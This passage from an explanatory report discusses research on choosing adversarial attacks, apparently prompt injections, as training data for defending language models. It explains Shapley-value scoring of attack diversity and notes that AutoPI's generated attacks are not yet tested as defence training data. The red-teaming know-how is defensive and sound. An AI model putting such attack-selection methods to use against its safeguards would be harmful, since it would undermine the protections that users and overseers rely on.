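Zhou and colleagues also note that the value of an attack depends on which others the defender already has. They measure it with the Shapley value from game theory, which is an attack's average contribution over every order in which a defender could add the attacks. Suppose two attacks expose the same weakness, and training on either one raises a safety score from 0.2 to 0.6. Whichever comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2. A third attack that always adds 0.3 would have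 a higher Shapley value than either, even though training on it alone raises the score less.

If a developer can train on only a few kinds of attack, this is a reason to choose ones that exploit different weaknesses over ones with the highest success rates. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing a set of attacks for its combined effect worked better than choosing those with the highest individual scores. Damianakis and Psounis intend AutoPI's attacks as training data for the same reason, but they haven't yet trained a defender on them, so whether its wider coverage improves defence is untested.
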